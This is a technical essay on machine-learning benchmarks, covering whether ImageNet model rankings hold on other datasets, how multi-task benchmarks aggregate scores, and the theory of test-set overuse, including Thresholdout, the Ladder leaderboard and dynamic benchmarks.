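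Researchers could make this worse by misjudging what their colleagues think. Michael et al. point out that young researchers may avoid a topic they consider important because they wrongly think the field doesn't value it. If so, publishing the survey's results should help. But respondents already guessed, on average, that 65% of their colleagues would agree with the criticism. Most probably didn't think their opinion was unusual, so reviewers' habits seem a better explanation than mistaken beliefs.

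Researchers also get something out of benchmarks besides publications. One PhD student told Hardy and colleagues that the job would be impossible without benchmarks, because everyone needs to know they are measuring the same thing. Testing can also be fun, and Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, quotes Liberman's description of training and testing a model over and over as an "addictive" gambling game.

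### From motives to models

Interviews and surveys are good evidence of what people want and what pressure they feel, especially when authors, dataset creators and product teams independently describe the same pressure. They are much weaker evidence of how benchmarks affect the models people build. Researchers may blame reviewers for choices they would have made anyway, and they can't report on models they never tried to build. The evidence also comes mainly from language research. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study, points out that we still know little about how researchers in the rest of computer science use language-model leaderboards.

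One of Hardy and colleagues' interviewees described late nights trying to swap in another saved version of a model before a release because the scores had been disappointing. Another said that a very bad score could be a "hammer blow" that ended a project. So benchmarks can affect which models get released and which projects continue, even at companies that wouldn't launch a product because of a good score.

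A creator of C4, a collection of web text that Google researchers used to train a language model called T5, gave Orr and Crawford an even clearer example. To remove pornography, the team deleted pages containing words from a public list of obscenities. The filter also removed a disproportionate amount of health information for LGBTQ people and of text in marginalised English dialects. The creator called it "very poor and boneheaded", but the team had thought it good enough because their main aim was to do well on standard benchmarks, few of which mention sex. The list was also quick to use and spared them from deciding what counted as pornography, so they might have used it whatever the benchmarks contained.

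## Experiments with a different dataset: would another standard have chosen other models?

Nobody can rerun the 2012 ImageNet contest with different photographs, but researchers can train the models that became famous through ImageNet on another dataset and compare the rankings. If the rankings differ, the choice of dataset helped decide which models won. Matching rankings would suggest that the same models in this group would probably have won under another dataset.

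It matters how the experimenters train the models. People choose a neural network's design, or architecture, such as the number of layers and the connections between them, before training sets its internal numbers. Experimenters can fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet by continuing its training on the new dataset, or they can train a network from scratch, starting from random numbers, so that nothing learned from ImageNet's pictures carries over.

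### Comparing two rankings

Suppose five models have these accuracies on two datasets (the numbers are invented):

| Model | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 62% |
| B | 85% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 57% |
| D | 75% | 50% |
| E | 70% | 41% |

All five do much worse on the second dataset, but the order is nearly the same. Kendall's τ (tau) measures this by taking the models two at a time. Five models make ten pairs. Nine pairs have the same order on both datasets and one pair, B and C, swaps, so

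τ = (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Spearman's ρ (rho) has the same scale but uses d, the difference between a model's two ranks, for n models:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Some studies instead use Pearson's r, which is 0.93 here. It compares the scores themselves and is highest when they lie on a rising straight line.

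These figures depend on which models are in the comparison. With only A, B and C, one of the three pairs is reversed and τ falls to 0.33. A study of models with similar scores can therefore find much less stable rankings than a study that includes weak models, even if both use the same two datasets.

### Famous designs mostly keep their order

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared 16 networks on 12 other image datasets, including pictures of food, birds, cars and aircraft. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%, counting only the first guess. By this stricter rule, AlexNet, the winner in 2012, scores about 57%. They then calculated how closely ImageNet accuracy matched average accuracy on the 12 datasets:

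| Use of the network | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet and left unchanged, with a simple classifier added | 0.99 |
| Trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| Trained from scratch on the new dataset | 0.55 |

The last figure combines datasets with very different results. The correlation was 0.86 on the five larger datasets, but only 0.29 on the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images, which is too low to distinguish from chance.

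The 0.99 also depended on training all the networks in the same way. When Kornblith and colleagues used the trained networks that developers had published, the correlation almost disappeared. They traced this to four training choices, including two common precautions against overfitting. Together these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but on the other datasets they made as much difference as switching from the best of the 16 networks to the worst. A developer who looked only at ImageNet scores could easily have made choices that left the network less useful for other datasets.

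In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it at the same scale. They started with LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned pictures from the web, and chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet categories, such as "cleats" and "batter". For each noun, they used a text-only language model to find 1,000 pictures whose captions were close in meaning to the noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels. To test how different the two datasets were, they trained a network to tell which one a picture came from, and it was right 97% of the time.

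They then trained nine designs from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). Knowing the ImageNet ranking could have led them to keep adjusting a design's settings until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they gave every design the same number of tuning attempts, fixed in advance, and widened the range of settings only if some design failed to train.

The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but their gains relative to AlexNet were nearly identical. The best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets, and across all nine designs these ratios had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets.

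Random labelling mistakes could produce this pattern. If a share q of the test labels is random, a model that would otherwise have accuracy a scores about

(1 − q) × a

because, with 1,000 categories, a random label almost never matches the model's answer. If 30% of the labels were random, 57% would become 40% and 85% would become 60%, almost exactly the range on ImageNot. This is only an illustration, since Salaudeen and Hardt didn't count the wrong labels and ImageNot's pictures may also be harder. But it shows how a dataset can give poor estimates of accuracy and still rank models correctly. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the ImageNot result led to a proof that, with unreliable annotators, it is best for ranking purposes to collect only one label per picture.

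The perfect match is probably partly luck. Some designs that are next to each other in the ranking, such as EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt, have very similar scores, and another training run could have reversed their order. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test pictures, ConvNeXt moved ahead of EfficientNet V2, but it did so on both datasets.

### Rankings as the main product of a benchmark

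Moritz Hardt concludes from such results, in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that model rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. An accuracy of 85% on ImageNet is a poor guide to accuracy on other pictures, but the ranking of two designs on ImageNet is useful elsewhere.

There is good evidence that scores on one dataset don't carry over to another. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested ImageNet models on LAIONet, a re-creation of ImageNet from web captions, and the models did significantly worse. They argue that ImageNet's makers chose pictures partly by how they looked, which made the examples of each category unusually stereotypical. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), models scored lower even on new test sets drawn to match the old one, but their ranking stayed much the same.

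As Freiesleben and Zezulka argue, a claim about other datasets needs its own evidence, so Hardt's conclusion depends on which ones researchers have tried.

### Studies that find a different order

In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) tested 500 randomly selected designs for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the type AlexNet belongs to. All the designs needed about the same amount of computation. They trained each one from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. They also made smaller versions of ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 categories, and compared each of the other datasets with the version closest to it in number of categories.

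| Dataset | Categories | ρ with ImageNet | ρ with the closest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects (museum specimens) | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Cifar100 (small photographs) | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracks in buildings) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Cifar10 (small photographs) | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural (outdoor scenes) | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
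| Powerline (power lines in landscapes) | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.51 |

On the three datasets with negative correlations, designs that did well on ImageNet tended to do worse than average. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that someone designing a network for these tasks would do better to pick at random than to follow ImageNet scores. The zero correlation for Concrete is less informative, because nearly every design was at least 99.5% accurate and their scores barely differed.

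The number of categories made a large difference. Rankings on the two-category version of ImageNet were practically unrelated to rankings on the full dataset, although the pictures came from the same collection. Depth seems to be one reason, since the best designs for ImageNet had at least ten blocks of layers, while the best for Powerline and Natural had fewer than ten. If the standard benchmark had had only two categories, researchers might have had less reason to make networks deeper.

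Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six datasets that people had collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each, with a lot of tuning for every network. Over the full range of networks, from AlexNet upwards, better ImageNet scores usually went with better results. Among those above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship was much weaker:

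| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Identify proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Identify animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Detect melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnose disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Grade diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Classify land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The slope is the gain on the task for each extra point on ImageNet. A network ten points better on ImageNet would be about 1.1 points better at identifying animals, but only 0.1 points better at grading eye disease.

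A flat line might only mean that a task is too easy. That explains the satellite images, where most networks exceeded 99%, but not the eye disease task, where scores could still improve, though not through better ImageNet designs. In a public competition on that task, Fang and colleagues found that more varied distortions of the training pictures raised the score by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With extra data and larger pictures as well, a 50-layer network scored 0.896 and a 152-layer network of the same family scored 0.890, even though the deeper one does better on ImageNet.

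The metric also affects which models come out ahead. The melanoma competition scored models on how well they ranked malignant pictures above benign ones, which suits a dataset where only 8.8% of the pictures are malignant. When Fang and colleagues used plain accuracy instead, the order of the models matched their ImageNet order more closely.

### Why the studies disagree

Most of these studies include Cifar10, which helps to separate the explanations. Tuggener and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation between ImageNet and Cifar10, while Kornblith and colleagues found a strong positive one, which Fang and colleagues reproduced. Salaudeen and Hardt also found that their nine designs kept roughly the same order on Cifar10 when trained from scratch. Since the dataset is the same, the difference must come from the models or the training. Nine famous designs from different years, spanning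 28 points on ImageNet, are easier to rank than 500 variations on one basic plan with the same computing budget. Tuggener and colleagues also used a very basic training recipe, which may have suited some designs better than others.

Close competition can't explain Fang and colleagues' results as easily. Their networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet spanned about 13 points, compared with nine points in Kornblith and colleagues' study. Both teams fine-tuned well-known designs, and the training sets were similar in size. But all 12 of Kornblith and colleagues' datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did, and none of Fang and colleagues' six did. The six were also further from ImageNet on an automated measure of visual difference.

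Visual difference from ImageNet explains only part of the result. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like ImageNet, yet they had the steepest slope, while ordinary photographs of cassava leaves had almost none. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks may help most on tasks with a lot of room for improvement.

Another large collection of web photographs would probably have worked about as well as ImageNet for choosing among famous designs. A collection of medical and scientific images might have given researchers less reason to adopt many of the later designs. Fang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. On every task except satellite images, a network's average score on the other practical datasets helped predict its performance, even after they accounted for its ImageNet score. A benchmark made from such datasets would therefore have contained useful information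 that ImageNet lacks.

Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNet may have been special as a benchmark only in its scale and diversity. But ImageNot kept the number of categories and the approximate number of pictures the same, so the experiment didn't test the effect of scale, and the other studies found that rankings can change when those numbers change. All nine designs were also neural networks, so the experiment can't show whether neural networks would have beaten support vector machines if the standard dataset had stayed as small as Caltech 101.

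### When a benchmark combines many tasks

Many benchmarks for language models combine several tasks into one ranking, so their designers also have to choose which tasks to include. An invented example with three models shows how much one task can matter:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average of all four | Average without task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 55 | 70 | 75 |
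| B | 74 | 66 | 70 | 78 | 72 | 70 |
| C | 70 | 74 | 69 | 63 | 69 | 71 |

Model B has the highest combined score across all four tasks, but without task 4 it comes last and model A wins. Task 4 has so much influence because the models' scores on it span 23 points, compared with 10 or fewer on each of the other tasks.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, tested how the choice of tasks changes model rankings in real benchmarks. They ranked about 55 language models on every possible selection of tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three. On VTAB, a set of 19 image tasks, rankings on single tasks had an average rank correlation (τ) of only about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and some correlations were negative.

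They call this a lottery because a method's success depends partly on whether its strengths match the tasks the field happens to have chosen. They also argue that the choice of tasks can favour one type of model. Of the eight tasks they count in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, seven involve comparing two or more pieces of text. This suits transformers, which can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. They think researchers might have put more work into convolutional networks for language if the benchmark had used other, equally reasonable tasks, but they didn't test this. Most of the SuperGLUE models were also closely related, so small changes could easily reorder them.

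One remedy is to count wins and ignore the size of the scores. In the invented example, each model is compared with two others on four tasks, for eight comparisons in all. A wins five, B wins four and C wins three, so A comes first and the wide gaps on task 4 no longer matter. But the order can change if two weak models are added. Suppose they come last on the first three tasks and beat only A on task 4. A gains six wins and B gains eight, so B now leads by 12 to 11, although neither model's scores have changed.

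Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, explain the problem by comparing tasks to voters and models to candidates. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about voting, then applies to any benchmark that combines rankings. With at least three models and three tasks, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible set of task rankings.
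- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, not on which other models take part.

Ranking models by counting wins fails the last condition. Zhang and Hardt showed this in practice with HELM, a large set of tests for language models, where adding weaker models changed the order of the leading ones.

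Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, so Zhang and Hardt measured their stability directly. They defined a benchmark's diversity as the disagreement between its tasks, from 0 if all tasks rank the models identically to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. For sensitivity, they replaced some of the labels in each task with random ones. This doesn't change the order of models within a task, but it shrinks the gaps between them and so reduces the task's influence on the average. They searched for the mixture of random labels that reversed the largest share of model pairs:

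| Benchmark | Diversity | Largest share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| OpenLLM (six tasks for open language models) | 0.82 | 54% |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96, though this was measured on existing benchmarks and need not hold for every possible one. The shares are worst cases, because the search could replace 99% or more of a task's labels, which practically removes the task. Still, the trade-off makes sense. If all the tasks rank the models the same way, their weights hardly matter, but a single task would have been enough. Once the rankings differ, the winner depends on the weights, so someone has to decide which tasks matter most.

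In his essay, Hardt accepts that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years don't extend to these benchmarks, and he gives a second reason. Language models differ in how much of their training data resembled the test, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was better prepared. Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before testing it.

### Designs that nobody developed

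The experiments with famous designs can only compare models that exist, and researchers developed nearly all of these in a field that used ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt show that the same nine designs would also have counted as improvements on another dataset, but not that researchers using that dataset would have invented them.

Missing designs could change the result a great deal. Suppose the first example had included a sixth model, F, that scored 60% on the first dataset and 65% on the second. F would have come last on the first dataset and first on the second, lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.2. But if the first dataset was the standard, F's inventor would probably have given up on it, and anyone comparing the published models would still find a τ of 0.8.

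Tuggener and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing designs at random, without regard to how well they did on ImageNet. Their rankings were among the least stable, as we would expect if the usual selection of models hides how much rankings differ between datasets. But their designs were also very similar in size, which could explain the unstable rankings too. And even these designs used standard parts, such as shortcut connections between layers, that had become popular through ImageNet.

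Dehghani and colleagues ask how far a different class of models might have come with the same time, talent and computing power. An automated search could answer a small part of this question by developing one group of designs on ImageNet and another on a very different dataset, then testing both groups on both datasets. The search would still be limited to the building blocks that people supplied.

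The competitions behind four of Fang and colleagues' datasets give some idea of what people build when they have a different target. Entrants changed parts of standard networks in ways that are less common in ImageNet research, combined several models and worked hard on cleaning or adding data. The winner of the protein competition used a single standard network and added metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. But entrants still mostly started with networks from the ImageNet years, because those were the ones available.

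## Mathematical theory: how repeated use of a test set can mislead

A benchmark that ranks models well can still give scores that are too high, especially after many researchers have used the same test set. Mathematicians can work out, without training any models, how far a model's score could exceed its true accuracy over the whole population of possible examples. That limit depends mainly on whether researchers choose their models before they see any scores.

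### Models fixed in advance

Suppose researchers choose k models in advance and score them all on the same n examples. For any one model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε:

chance of a miss ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

The chance that at least one of the k models misses by that much is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2k e^(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

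ε = √( ln(40k) / (2n) )

With 10,000 examples, ε is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.2 for 500 models and 3.0 for a million. The worst error grows like √((log k)/n), which rises so slowly with the number of models, k, that one test set can serve for a huge number of them.

### Models chosen after seeing scores

In practice, researchers look at a score and then decide what to try next. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) calls this the "garden of the forking paths", a term from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. The formula above no longer applies, because a model that depends on earlier scores also depends on the test examples used to compute those scores.

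One repair is to count every model the researcher might have chosen, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) do in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, from none right to all right. A researcher with a fixed way of reacting to scores could therefore choose among up to n + 1 second models, (n + 1)² third models, and (n + 1)^(k−1) k-th models. If we treat these as fixed in advance, the logarithm in the formula becomes roughly k log n. Sharper proofs remove the log n, so the worst error grows like √(k/n).

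If the number of submissions rises from 500 to 50,000, a test needs about 1.5 times as many examples to keep the same limit on the worst error when the models are fixed in advance, but 100 times as many when they depend on earlier scores.

### A majority vote of random guesses

A simple example shows that errors of this size can happen. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no questions whose recorded answers come from coin tosses, so no model can do better than 50% on new questions of this kind. If 500 programs guess at random, their scores typically fall within about half a point of 50%, and the best one gets about 51.5%.

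Someone who uses all 500 scores can do much better:

1. Submit the 500 sets of random answers and note their scores.
2. Reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that a set with 49.4% becomes one with 50.6%.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of all 500 sets.

After the reversals, the sets score 50.4% on average, so about 252 of the 500 are right on a typical question, instead of 250. The number of right answers usually varies by only about 11, so two extra votes often change the result. The majority is right on about 57% of the questions. Its true accuracy is still 50%, because the reversals were based only on these 10,000 coin tosses.

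As long as k is much smaller than n, the gain is about 0.32 × √(k/n). These are the expected scores for different numbers of submissions:

| Sets of random answers | Best single set | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 500 | 51.5% | 57.1% |
| 2,000 | 51.7% | 63.9% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) proved that this kind of voting gains an amount proportional to √(k/n). In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) simulated it on a 1,000-question test and reached about 80% within 1,000 submissions. This agrees with the last row of the table, where the number of submissions also equals the number of questions.

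Only the final vote depends on earlier scores, so a researcher can overfit badly without a long series of adjustments. Overfitting doesn't require bad intentions either. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each described by 10,000 variables. All the variables and labels were random. The analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label on the training set and, as a precaution, kept only those that correlated in the same direction on the test set. A model combining the best 500 of these variables scored over 63% on both sets, though its true accuracy was 50%. Because the analyst had used the test set to choose the variables, it could no longer provide a fair score for the finished model.

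### The reusable holdout

The obvious remedy is to collect a new test set after every decision, which is usually too expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead limit what an analyst can learn from the old one. Their program, Thresholdout, keeps the test set (also called a holdout set) hidden and works like this:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program calculates its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
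2. If the two figures are within a threshold, such as four points, the program reports the training accuracy. The analyst could have calculated that figure anyway, and learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
3. If they are further apart, the program reports the holdout accuracy with some random noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

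For example, if a model scores 90% on the training set and 88% on the holdout set, the program would report 90%. If the scores are 90% and 82%, it might report 82.6%. The program also adds noise to the threshold, so its answer reveals little when the gap between the scores is close to the threshold.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person in it. In Thresholdout, the noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect the answers, so an analyst learns too little about individual examples to fit a model to their peculiarities.

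Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of holdout examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, as it does for models fixed in advance, and roughly with the square root of the budget, so a budget of 100 needs about ten times as many examples as a budget of one. Analysts can ask a practically unlimited number of questions if few of their models overfit the training data.

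In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. When 20 of the variables were related to the labels, the analyst could still find a good model. However, the experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover it.

Thresholdout's main weakness is its limited budget for bad hypotheses. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that it can handle at most roughly n² of them, where n is the number of holdout examples. Some limit of this kind seems unavoidable because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² arbitrary questions when each may depend on the previous answers.

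### The Ladder

Entrants in a competition mainly want to know who has the best model so far, so the competition doesn't need an accurate score for every submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses this to avoid the n² limit. Its leaderboard changes a team's score only when a new submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin.

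Suppose the margin is one point and a team's displayed score is 80%. The team submits models that score 80.6%, 78.9% and 81.3% on the hidden test set. After the first two, the leaderboard still shows 80%, so the team can't tell which was better. After the third, it shows 81%.

The safeguard works because a score between 0 and 1 can rise by a margin of η only about 1/η times. Most submissions get no new information, so far fewer histories are possible than on an ordinary leaderboard. The logarithm of their number is about (log k)/η, instead of k log n. Putting this into the formula for fixed models gives an error of roughly

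√( (log k) / (ηn) )

and rounding the score adds an error of about η. A small margin makes the display more precise but lets more information out. The two errors are equal when η is about the cube root of (log k)/n.

Blum and Hardt's guarantee follows this reasoning. With high probability, the displayed score always stays within a constant multiple of

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

of the best true accuracy among the submissions so far. The guarantee assumes that the test examples come independently from a single population, that scores have a fixed range, and that the leaderboard is the only source of information about the hidden labels. If each team has its own Ladder, it also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. It doesn't assume that entrants are honest or limit how often they submit.

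The drawback is a loss of precision. If we ignore the logarithm and the constant, the error is 4.6 points with 10,000 examples, much larger than the gaps that usually separate leading models. According to Zheng, a precision of one point requires about a million examples. Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a version that sets the margin with a statistical test of whether the new submission is better than the previous best.

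They tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The ranking barely changed, with only a few swaps among the top ten. This suggests the method does little harm, but it is weaker evidence that the method prevents overfitting, because the original leaderboard had hardly overfitted. In a separate simulation with 4,000 random labels, a voting attack pushed the ordinary leaderboard's score far from its true value, while the Ladder kept the error small.

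Zheng found a way to defeat the automatic margin. An entrant submits answers that are half yes and half no, then swaps one yes with one no at each attempt. The margin is tiny when two submissions differ in only two answers, so getting both right counts as a clear improvement. Zheng shows that the error of the ordinary Ladder grows with the cube root of the number of accounts a person holds. Someone who opens a new account for each submission sees every score, as on a normal leaderboard.

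A leaderboard isn't safe even if it hides the scores and shows only exact ranks. An entrant with two accounts can change one answer at a time, see whether one account overtakes the other, and eventually get every answer right.

Hardt later improved the Ladder by adding noise, which reduces the error from about n^(−1/3) to about n^(−2/5). With 10,000 examples, that is 2.5 points instead of 4.6, again ignoring constants and logarithms. He also proved that no leaderboard whose updates stay very close to the actual test scores can beat the original rate, so some noise is necessary to improve on it. These results leave the best possible rate open, but it can't be better than √((log k)/n), the rate for models fixed in advance.

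Thresholdout and the Ladder need someone to keep the test labels secret and run the scoring, so they are of little use for most research benchmarks, whose test data is public.

### Why researchers may overfit less than they could

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often behave as if they were using a Ladder. Someone who only wants to know whether a new model is well above the previous best ignores most of the information in the scores. This fits a field so focused on the state of the art. But researchers see exact scores, publish results for several versions of a model, and often treat gains of a fraction of a point, which a real Ladder would hide, as progress.

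Another explanation is that models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to much newer networks. For each pair, they counted the images on which both models were right or both were wrong. If mistakes were independent, two models with 75.6% accuracy would match in this way on about

0.756² + 0.244² = 63%

of the images. Across all the pairs, whose accuracies vary, the expected average was 62%, but the actual average was 85%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

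Two similar models get lucky on the same test images, so if one model's score is close to its true accuracy, the other's probably is too. Testing the second therefore adds little risk of a misleading score. Random guessers, by contrast, get lucky on different images, and a majority vote can combine their lucky guesses into a misleadingly high score.

Mania and colleagues calculated how many models could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use as a test set, with a 95% chance that every score would be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. If all the models had 75.6% accuracy, the standard method gave 257,397. Accounting for how similar pairs of models are raised this number about fourfold. It rose to about 100 million under a stronger assumption, that all models get the easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest. This assumption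 isn't exactly true, but they argue that the number is probably even higher for real models.

These figures are for models fixed in advance. When the choice of model depends on earlier scores, we have to count every model that researchers might have tried. With 50,000 images, there could be 2.5 billion possible models by the third attempt if every score led to a different choice. Researchers don't react that precisely, and Mania and colleagues prove tighter limits for cases where the possible models are similar enough, but they don't show that the whole field's choices meet that condition.

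They did find high similarity between models in one automated search, which chose new network designs partly by how earlier ones had performed. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the search's 20 highest-rated designs averaged 96.9% accuracy. Pairs of them matched on 97.6% of the images, compared with about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. A search that makes small changes to one basic design may therefore carry less risk of overfitting the test set than one would expect from the number of models it tries.

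Two models that match on 85% of images can still differ by up to 15 points in accuracy, so the explanation based on model similarity is compatible with substantial real progress.

### More possible answers make overfitting harder

The majority vote on yes/no questions works because reversing a wrong answer makes it right. On ImageNet, knowing that an answer is wrong still leaves 999 possible categories. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove that the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers, m. With k submissions and n test examples, the gain is at most about √(k/(mn)) while k is below roughly n/m, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

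Their practical method gains only about √(k/(m²n)), so it needs m² times as many submissions for the same effect. They also describe a stronger method that recovers the labels of part of the test set exactly, but it generally takes too much computation to be practical. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later closed the remaining gap in the theory.

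Feldman and colleagues also tried to overfit ImageNet on purpose. They started with a standard network that got 75.1% of the 50,000 images right, and made 5,200 submissions for each method:

| Method | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Use the network's confidence in each category to guide the guesses | 0.42 points |
| Also change answers only on the 10,000 images where it is least confident | 1.44 points |
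| Also choose only between its two favourite categories for each image | 3.0 points |

By comparison, the majority vote would gain about ten points on a yes/no test of the same size with the same number of submissions. The comparison is imperfect because the vote starts from random guesses, which leave more room to improve. Still, three points is a small gain from thousands of submissions designed only to exploit the test set.

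The last row of the table also shows how this protection can weaken. The correct category was among the network's top two predictions for 85.3% of the images, so a good model can reduce a question with a thousand possible answers to something close to a choice between two. Tests with only a few options per question have less protection to begin with.

Feldman and colleagues think a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to do all this by accident. But the voting resembles boosting, a common way to build a strong model from many weak ones. A team that picks models by their test scores and combines them could unintentionally overfit in much the same way.

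### Benchmarks that keep adding hard examples

Some researchers have proposed dynamic benchmarks, which change the test instead of protecting it. People look for examples that the current model gets wrong, add them to the data, and ask model builders to try again. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study whether this leads to better models. New examples could stop people from overfitting an old test set without making their models any better, so this question is separate from whether a score is inflated.

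Their mathematical version is optimistic. In each round, builders produce a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data, and annotators then find all the kinds of examples it gets wrong. The next dataset gives equal weight to the original data and to the mistakes from each earlier round. At the end, the models from all the rounds vote.

Three rounds greatly reduce the error, because a vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. The first model's mistakes make up half the data in the second round, so the second model, whose error on that data is at most ε, is wrong on at most a share 2ε of those mistakes. Both models are therefore wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the original population. The corresponding limits for the other two pairs are 3ε² and 6ε², so the vote's error is at most 11ε², or 0.11% if ε is 1%.

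After that, progress can stall. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow. Further rounds may still reduce the error by a constant factor, but they can't guarantee another drop like the one from ε to ε².

The cause is a kind of forgetting, in which new models can lose abilities that earlier ones had as the dataset grows. After ten rounds of collecting mistakes, the data has 11 equally weighted parts. A model can then meet an overall error target of ε while being wrong on up to 11ε of one part, if it makes no mistakes on the others.

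Mislabelled examples make this worse. If some labels are random, no model can reliably predict them, so annotators keep finding "mistakes" on those examples. When the share of random labels is larger than ε, these examples can make up a substantial part of the dataset within a limited number of rounds. Builders then work on questions with no learnable answer, and their models may get worse at ordinary ones.

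A layered design does better. The organisers run three rounds, combine the resulting models into one, and treat that process as a single step. After three such steps, the error is at most a constant times ε³. This takes nine rounds of data collection, and adding a third layer would raise that to 27. Shirali and colleagues knew of no real dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20.

They also simulated the simple design on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only examples that an existing model had labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and gave more weight to each new model's mistakes. The error levelled off above zero in both cases. This shows that stalling can happen on real datasets as well as in theory, though the simulations reused existing examples instead of asking people to find new ones.

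The assumption of perfect annotators weakens the positive result more than the negative one. The predicted improvement over three rounds depends on annotators finding every kind of mistake, which real annotators can't do. But if progress can stall even with perfect annotators, less capable ones are unlikely to remove the problem.

### What worst-case bounds predict

A limit such as √(k/n) covers every possible way of using the scores, including deliberate attempts to exploit them, so it doesn't measure how much a typical researcher overfits. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions. This is consistent with the theory, which doesn't assume that entrants use the scores as the majority vote does.

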